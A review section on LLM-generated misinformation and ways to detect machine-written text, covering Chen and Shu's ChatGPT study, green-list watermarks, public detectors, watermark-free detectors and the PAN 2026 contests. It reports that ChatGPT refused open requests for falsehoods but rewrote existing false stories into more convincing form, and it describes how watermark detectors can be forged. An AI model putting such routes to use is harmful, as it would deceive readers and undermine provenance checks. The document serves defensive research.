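The call also asked for work on watermarks, the detection of AI-generated text and the social effects of LLM misinformation, but no known PDLM paper deals with any of these topics. The organizers had published on most of them elsewhere, and that work is the best available guide to the thinking behind the call, especially about people who use LLMs to deceive and about detecting machine-written text.

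### Spotting falsehoods that ChatGPT wrote

Kai Shu was working on deliberate misuse well before the workshop. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) sorted LLM misinformation by type (such as fake news, rumors or conspiracy theories), subject, kind of error, source and intent. Intent separates users who unknowingly pass on a hallucination from those who ask for a falsehood. Source is how the text was produced, and they distinguished seven methods. In one, the model invents details in response to an ordinary request for news. In two, the user openly asks for misinformation, with or without naming a subject. The other four start from an existing text, which the model paraphrases, rewrites in a more convincing style, expands from a few sentences or, if the text is true, distorts.

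The researchers tried each method 100 times on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It refused more than 90% of the open requests for misinformation but none of the requests to paraphrase, rewrite or expand a text that was already false. The editing requests look routine, and there is no reason for a model to refuse them unless it detects the falsehood.

Chen and Shu then recruited ten people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs. Each judged whether about 650 news items were factual, going only by their own impression. One hundred of the items were human-written false stories from the PolitiFact collection, and ChatGPT wrote the rest. GPT-4 also judged PolitiFact stories and ChatGPT's versions of them. The table shows the share of falsehoods that the recruits and GPT-4 each recognized.

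| Text | Ten readers (%) | GPT-4, answering directly (%) | GPT-4, reasoning step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written original | 40.7 | 48.6 | 62.6 |
| Paraphrased by ChatGPT | 38.4 | 41.7 | 56.0 |
| Rewritten to be more convincing | 24.2 | 34.8 | 53.6 |
| Expanded from the opening sentences | 21.4 | 22.0 | 41.6 |

The readers did worst on news that ChatGPT had made up, recognizing 9.6% of it as false, while GPT-4 recognized 10%. This isn't very surprising, because someone who can't look anything up has little chance of noticing a false date or an invented name. Machine-written falsehoods were not always harder to recognize than human-written ones. On celebrity stories, GPT-4 answering directly recognized about 4% of the human-written falsehoods and 5% of ChatGPT's versions.

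Every item was false, so a reader who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore doesn't show how well the readers could tell false stories from true ones written in the same polished style.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the LLM. Paraphrasing alone made almost no difference to whether readers recognized a story as false, but rewriting it to sound calm and informative made a large difference. A competent human editor given the same instruction might have achieved the same result, but Chen and Shu did not test this. In the expanded stories, ChatGPT had to supply new material as well as a new style. Chen and Shu also measured only recognition, not whether readers would have shared the stories or acted on them.

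### Misuse beyond the article

These detection rates are out of date because the models behind them are obsolete. Researchers also now study a wider range of misuse. In their July 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues treat LLMs as a tool for attackers, a tool for defenders, and a weak point in fact-checking systems that attackers can target. They also ask whether each attack takes place in the content itself, the social reactions around it, the evidence that a fact-checker would consult, or the checking process.

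For example, a false story about a failing bank might come with hundreds of fake comments from worried customers and a fake analyst's report for a fact-checking system to find. The comments are a problem for detectors such as Bi-GCN, which use replies as evidence and performed well in the PDLM study of misinformation detection.

In their survey, Wei and colleagues found published defenses against malicious comments, fabricated evidence, and falsehoods that an LLM writes or restyles. They found none aimed specifically at messages personalized for their audience, long coordinated campaigns, or attempts to manipulate which documents a search returns. Platforms may have unpublished protections, so these gaps in the research may not exist in practice. Wei and colleagues consider detecting machine-written text a natural first defense against synthetic news, as long as such text keeps recognizable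 traces.

### Marking text as a model writes it

Tracing a text to a machine doesn't show whether it is true. A perfect detector of machine-written text would have flagged ChatGPT's paraphrases in Chen and Shu's test and passed the human originals, which made the same false claims. Tracing is still useful when the origin matters, for instance if a supposed eyewitness account came from a chatbot.

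The most reliable kind of tracing needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the scheme that much later work builds on. Before the model writes each token, a program seeds a random number generator with the previous token and uses it to split the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share $\gamma$ of all tokens, and a red list containing the rest. The program then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token, and the model picks its next token using the adjusted scores.

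With $\delta = 2$, if a green word and a red word were the only candidates and equally likely, the green word's chance would rise from 50% to 88%. But if a red word started with a 99.9% chance, such as "Obama" after "Barack", its chance would fall only to about 99.3%. The watermark thus affects the choice mainly where several words are plausible.

Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. If $G$ of a text's $T$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

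$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and a text of 200 tokens has 130 green ones. A writer who knew nothing of the lists would use about 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 7.07$, so $z = 30/7.07 \approx 4.24$. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of $z > 4$, which unmarked text should pass by chance about 3 times in 100,000. This text would only just count as marked, since 128 green tokens would not have been enough. Even at that low error rate, a large platform that tested ten million human-written posts of this length would wrongly flag about 300.

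In an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, marked texts of about 200 tokens contained 160 green tokens on average, and the test caught 98.4% of the texts. It mainly missed predictable passages, including some that the model had memorized, because the watermark has little effect where there is only one natural next word. The test can also mistake human writing for marked text if a person repeats a phrase that happens to be green, since each repetition raises the score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

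A missing watermark is poor evidence that a person wrote a text, because the text could also have come from a model that doesn't add one.

### A detector that the public can use

In the 2023 scheme, anyone who can run the test can also add the mark, because both require the same key. If a company published its key so that journalists could check texts, a forger could use it to mark a fake as the chatbot's work. If the company kept the key secret, everyone else would have to rely on it to run the test.

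Three PDLM organizers, Liu, Hu and Yu, worked on this problem. In *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023) replace the key with two small neural networks. The company keeps the generator private. This network takes five tokens at a time and classifies the last one as green or not. The company can publish the detector, which takes a whole text and outputs only whether it is marked.

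The researchers used the generator to label tokens, calculated $z$ for each sequence, and trained the detector to predict whether $z$ passed the threshold. Working out which tokens are green from the detector's output is much harder, since a yes or no about a whole text gives little information about individual tokens. The generator and detector share the layers that turn tokens into numbers. Without this sharing, the detector's F1 fell by 72 points on average, which made it nearly useless.

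Liu and colleagues tested the method on three models with up to 7 billion weights, using 500 human-written and 500 marked texts of about 200 tokens in each test. On average, the detector missed 1.8% of the marked texts and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the human ones. The corresponding figures for a detector that uses the key were 0.5% and 0.1%.

A false alarm for one human text in 250 may be tolerable in a rough first screening, but not in a system that accuses students of cheating. The rate in other settings is also hard to predict. For two of the models, the threshold was only $z = 1$, which in theory about 16% of unmarked texts should exceed. Far fewer did, so the standard formula evidently doesn't describe these scores well, and the error rate has to be measured. With 500 human texts, each false alarm adds 0.2 percentage points to the measured rate.

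Attempts to reconstruct the generator from the detector did no better than chance once the generator processed enough tokens at a time. This is good evidence that the methods the researchers tried don't work, but it doesn't establish that the mark is "unforgeable". The mark also survived one round of rewriting, but the researchers didn't test heavier rewriting.

*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent scheme that keeps the key with the company but lets outsiders verify the answer. It is designed for organizations that want to check their own confidential documents. The organization's software disguises each token and its context before sending them to the company. The company applies its key without being able to read the text, and returns a proof that it used the right key. The organization then counts the green tokens and runs the test itself. Luan and colleagues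 set the test to allow ten false alarms per million unmarked texts and observed six.

| Watermark | Marked texts detected (%) | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023 | 98.4 | 0.003 (calculated) |
| Liu and colleagues, public detector | 98.2 | 0.4 (measured) |
| Luan and colleagues, 2026 | 99.4 | 0.0006 (measured) |

All three detection rates are for intact texts of about 200 tokens. Paraphrasing substantially weakened every scheme that Luan and colleagues tested, and *EntroBench* (2026) reports that common edits by users who aren't trying to hide anything can do the same. Luan and colleagues also showed that, for all three green-list detectors they tried, a person with access to the detector's exact answers can construct text that falsely tests positive. A positive result is therefore much better evidence when nobody had a motive to fake it.

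Luan and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark synthetic text so that others can detect it. This should help detect text from ordinary users of large chatbots. But someone planning a disinformation campaign can look for a model that doesn't mark its text, so detectors that don't need a mark are still worth working on.

### Detectors that need no watermark

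Some of these detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine text. Others use the fact that a language model tends to choose words that it considers likely, while people are less predictable. Fast-DetectGPT, an influential detector of this second sort, calculates

$$\frac{\sum_t \left[\log q(x_t) - \mathbb{E}\log q(\tilde{x}_t)\right]}{\sqrt{\sum_t \operatorname{Var}\left(\log q(\tilde{x}_t)\right)}}$$

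Here $q(x_t)$ is the probability a language model assigns to the actual token at position $t$, and $\tilde{x}_t$ is a token a model might have produced there instead. A high result means the text is about as predictable as the model's own writing, or more so.

*AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches by learning from examples how to transform the log-probabilities so that human and machine texts separate more clearly. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. Their method improved on the best alternative by 12.5% to 37% when they had access to the model that wrote the text. For closed models, they had to substitute another model's probabilities, and the gains were at most 20%.

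False alarms are easier to control with a watermark. Its green lists are random, so a person's style should not affect the score, and the false alarm rate can be calculated. Without a watermark, only the model's own text has predictable scores. Zhou and colleagues can therefore set a threshold that misses, say, 5% of long machine-written texts, but how many people are wrongly accused depends on how those people write. This is a practical concern for non-native English writers, and Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research on bias against them.

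*Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) compared six watermarks with two detectors that don't need a watermark, using text from six sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. No method was best in every test. The watermark-free detectors did better on short texts, where there are few tokens to count, and the watermarks were more reliable when the researchers changed individual words.

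### The PAN contests of 2026

PAN, a series of shared tasks on authorship and text forensics, tests detection systems on data their developers haven't seen. In its *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* task, teams had to decide whether a person or an AI had written an essay, news report or piece of fiction. The organizers told the LLMs to imitate particular human authors, and planned to include unfamiliar models and ways of disguising text in the final test. Systems could decline to answer.

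The organizers' simple word-frequency classifier had a mean score of 0.978 on the practice data. The final test was evidently harder. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry that came seventh with a mean score of 0.887. Its AUC was 0.891, compared with 0.979 for the same system on the 2025 test. An AUC of 0.891 means that the system ranks a machine text above a human one about 89% of the time. AUC does not measure the rate of false accusations, which depends on the threshold the user sets.

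In another PAN task, teams had to tell human from AI solutions to problems. All the training examples were about mathematics, but 84% of the test was about other fields, mostly business. Condrey's first classifier fell from a macro-F1 of 0.97 on practice data to 0.69 on the test. One cue it had learned was a "Final Answer" heading, which appeared in 94% of the training examples and in none of the test.

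Condrey did much better by asking two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and using the classifier only when they disagreed. This raised the score to 0.85 and won first place among nine teams. Most of the remaining errors were on short texts with few clues, where both models tended to answer "AI", which is the worse mistake if a person's reputation is at stake.

PAN also held its first watermarking contest, using political speeches as the texts. In *Overview of PAN 2026*, Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) explain that they wanted methods for marking existing text of any origin, so that a newspaper, for example, could authenticate its own articles. Such a mark identifies whoever applied it and doesn't imply that a machine wrote the text.

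Teams inserted their marks, the organizers altered the marked texts in ways they had not disclosed, and the teams then used their detectors to search for the marks. According to PAN's *Text Watermarking*, the final score was similarity to the original text multiplied by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on marked and on unmarked texts. The winning system scored 0.818, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4% and almost no change in meaning. The baseline, the 2023 green-list scheme, scored 0.633, with a balanced accuracy of 72.0%. It also changed the wording almost completely, presumably because it can mark text only while a model is writing, so a model had to rewrite each speech.

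The winner's 82.4% is well below the detection rates for intact text. It also combines two errors with very different consequences. The system could have missed 35% of the marked texts and flagged no unmarked ones, or caught every marked text and wrongly flagged 35% of the unmarked ones.
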